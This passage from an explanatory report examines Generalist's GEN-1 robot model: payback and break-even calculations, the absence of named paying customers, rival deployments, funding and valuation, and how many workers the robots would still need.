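Besides training the model, somebody also has to mount the arms, arrange the supply of parts and connect the robot to the rest of the line. In *General Robotics, led by Microsoft vets, says its AI has cut robot*, Bishop (2026) reports on a startup whose software automates much of the engineering that keeps robots stuck in pilot projects. The startup says it has cut setup from a month to hours. In *Generalist*, the research firm Sacra lists maintenance, safety certification and integration work for each customer as things that could stop Generalist from turning pilots into regular business.

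Generalist doesn't appear to have published any prices, so a buyer has to estimate the payback time from assumptions. For example, a complete system might cost 120,000 dollars and do work that costs 24 dollars an hour in wages, with supervision, power and software costing 6 dollars an hour. It would then save 18 dollars an hour and pay for itself after about 6,700 hours, or 3.3 years of single shifts. If jams cut its output by a fifth, it would save only 13.20 dollars an hour and take about 4.5 years to pay for itself. Running two shifts a day would halve both times.

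### A fixed machine or a learned policy?

A conventional machine with a fixture is usually the best choice for a company that makes millions of boxes of one type, because the company pays for the expensive engineering once and spreads the cost over all of them.

The engineering cost matters more when products change often. In its post on GEN-1.5, Generalist writes that programming a robot has traditionally taken experts months. If setting up a new product costs $S_m$ with a conventional machine and $S_p$ with a learned policy, and each box then costs $c_m$ or $c_p$ to fold, the two methods cost the same at

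$$N = \frac{S_m - S_p}{c_p - c_m}$$

boxes. With setup costs of 20,000 and 2,000 dollars, and a machine that saves 3 cents per box, $N$ is 600,000. GEN-1 would need about 15 months of single shifts to fold that many at the 236 boxes an hour from the jam example. The policy would be cheaper for a box that changes every season, and the machine for one that stays the same for years. These costs are invented, but a buyer can put real quotes into the same formula.

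Some jobs have no good conventional solution at any volume. Barry told Automated that flexible objects such as cables are very hard to model and therefore hard to write code for. In his experience, a camera, a little data and a foundation model work much better than anything else he has tried. Sacra sees an opportunity in repair and refurbishment, where products arrive in varying condition and no fixture can fit all of them. It considers servicing robot vacuums an early example.

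The stronger commercial argument for GEN-1 is that it can cope with variety, which its published results don't test very well. Folding 200 boxes in a row is impressive for a learned policy, but it is close to the kind of work that conventional machines do best. Generalist hasn't published a success rate for a mixed stream of boxes, phones or vacuums. A buyer with 30 box sizes would learn more from a trial with all 30 than from another long run with one size.

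### Who is using GEN-1?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have named a paying GEN-1 customer or published the results of a pilot. Generalist has had early-access partners since April. Barry said some of them were "getting very excited" about how close their tasks were to deployment, which suggests those tasks weren't deployed yet. In June, Union Square Ventures wrote that GEN-1's performance was sufficient for deployments and that Generalist was working with "select early adopters". As an investor, the firm has good access to such information but also a reason to present it favourably.

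*Accelerating the next phase of physical AI*, Generalist's June funding announcement, is more cautious in one respect than the company's earlier wording. It repeats that GEN-1 crosses into commercial viability, but describes "traction toward" the thresholds that real deployments require. It also mentions "data from real businesses" as a source of better models. That data could come from robots doing paid work or from employees wearing data hands, so it isn't clear evidence of deployment.

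Florence told Forbes that GEN-1 could help off-the-shelf robots with work such as folding laundry and kitting. Both are among the six April jobs, but Generalist published no success rate for either. The three jobs with a 99% success rate would be safer first products, though Florence may know of more demand for folding and kitting.

The agreement with Elite Robots doesn't add a customer either, because Elite Robots supplied arms for data collection and testing. It also offers technical support for commercial deployment, and it advertises an average of 100,000 hours between failures for its arms. That is more than 11 years of continuous operation, whereas GEN-1 would fail to fold a box about every 20 minutes. A broken arm is much more serious than a spoiled box, but the arm clearly doesn't limit reliability here.

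Generalist is also still deciding how to sell its model. Castellanos told Mitchell in August that some customers want a complete system, including hardware, while others already own robot arms and want only the model. Buyers of the complete system would have one supplier to call when the line stops. Buyers of the model alone would pay for less equipment but would need their own robot engineers, and a failure could be caused by either Generalist's model or another company's arm. Castellanos said Generalist hadn't settled on a business model because its model was improving so fast. Sacra's outside estimate is that the company will charge for pilots first and then sign deployment contracts.

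Rival models have more documented commercial use. Physical Intelligence's model has worked in a laundry and a warehouse. The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026) reports that Skild AI's model runs hundreds of factory machines and earns revenue. Kahn's *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (2026) describes an early deployment of Nomagic's model on warehouse robots. These reports don't show that the rival models are more reliable. The laundry robot still needed people 8% of the time, so some businesses will evidently accept a robot that needs regular help.

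The waitlist for GEN-1.5 shows that companies are interested, but Generalist hasn't said how many are on it or how many it has admitted. A company that joins now will probably never use GEN-1 itself.

### What investors have paid for

Generalist doesn't need sales to survive in the near future. It had raised about $140 million by the end of 2025, when investors valued it at $440 million. In June 2026 it raised another $400 million. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) reports that the $2 billion valuation includes the new money, so investors valued the company at $1.6 billion before the investment.

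In August, SiliconANGLE's *Robotics AI startup Generalist reportedly raises $200M* (2026) reported a further funding round led by the venture firm 8VC. 智东西's *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026) cites a US Securities and Exchange Commission filing that lists about $198 million raised out of a planned $208 million, and adds that the valuation was higher than in June. This brings the total raised to almost $740 million.

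Valuations like these reflect what investors expect and can be far ahead of a company's current business. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, went public in November at a value of $2.5 billion. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) found that Agility had earned $174,362 in the first half of the year and that customers had confirmed only one deployment, although nine facilities had committed to using its robots. Generalist is private and publishes no revenue, so its valuation can't show whether GEN-1 is selling.

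### Jobs in warehouses and factories

There seems to be no published evidence on how GEN-1 or similar learned robot arms have affected employment. With so few confirmed deployments, an effect would be hard to find. But Generalist chooses tasks that companies pay people to do, so a successful product would take over some of that work. Sacra cites US labour statistics that give employers a reason to be interested in such a product. In the first quarter of 2026, productivity rose by only 0.3%, while labour costs per unit of output rose by 1.8%.

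How many people box-folding robots still need depends on how much loading and unloading they require, as well as how often they fail. At three failures an hour and two minutes per failure, each robot takes up six minutes of a worker's time per hour. If someone must also spend a minute loading cardboard and removing boxes for every 20 boxes, that adds about 15 minutes. One person could look after two robots comfortably, or almost three with no time to spare. Raising the success rate to 99.99% would increase the limit only to four. Automating the loading and removal instead would increase it to ten, even if the success rate stayed at 99%.
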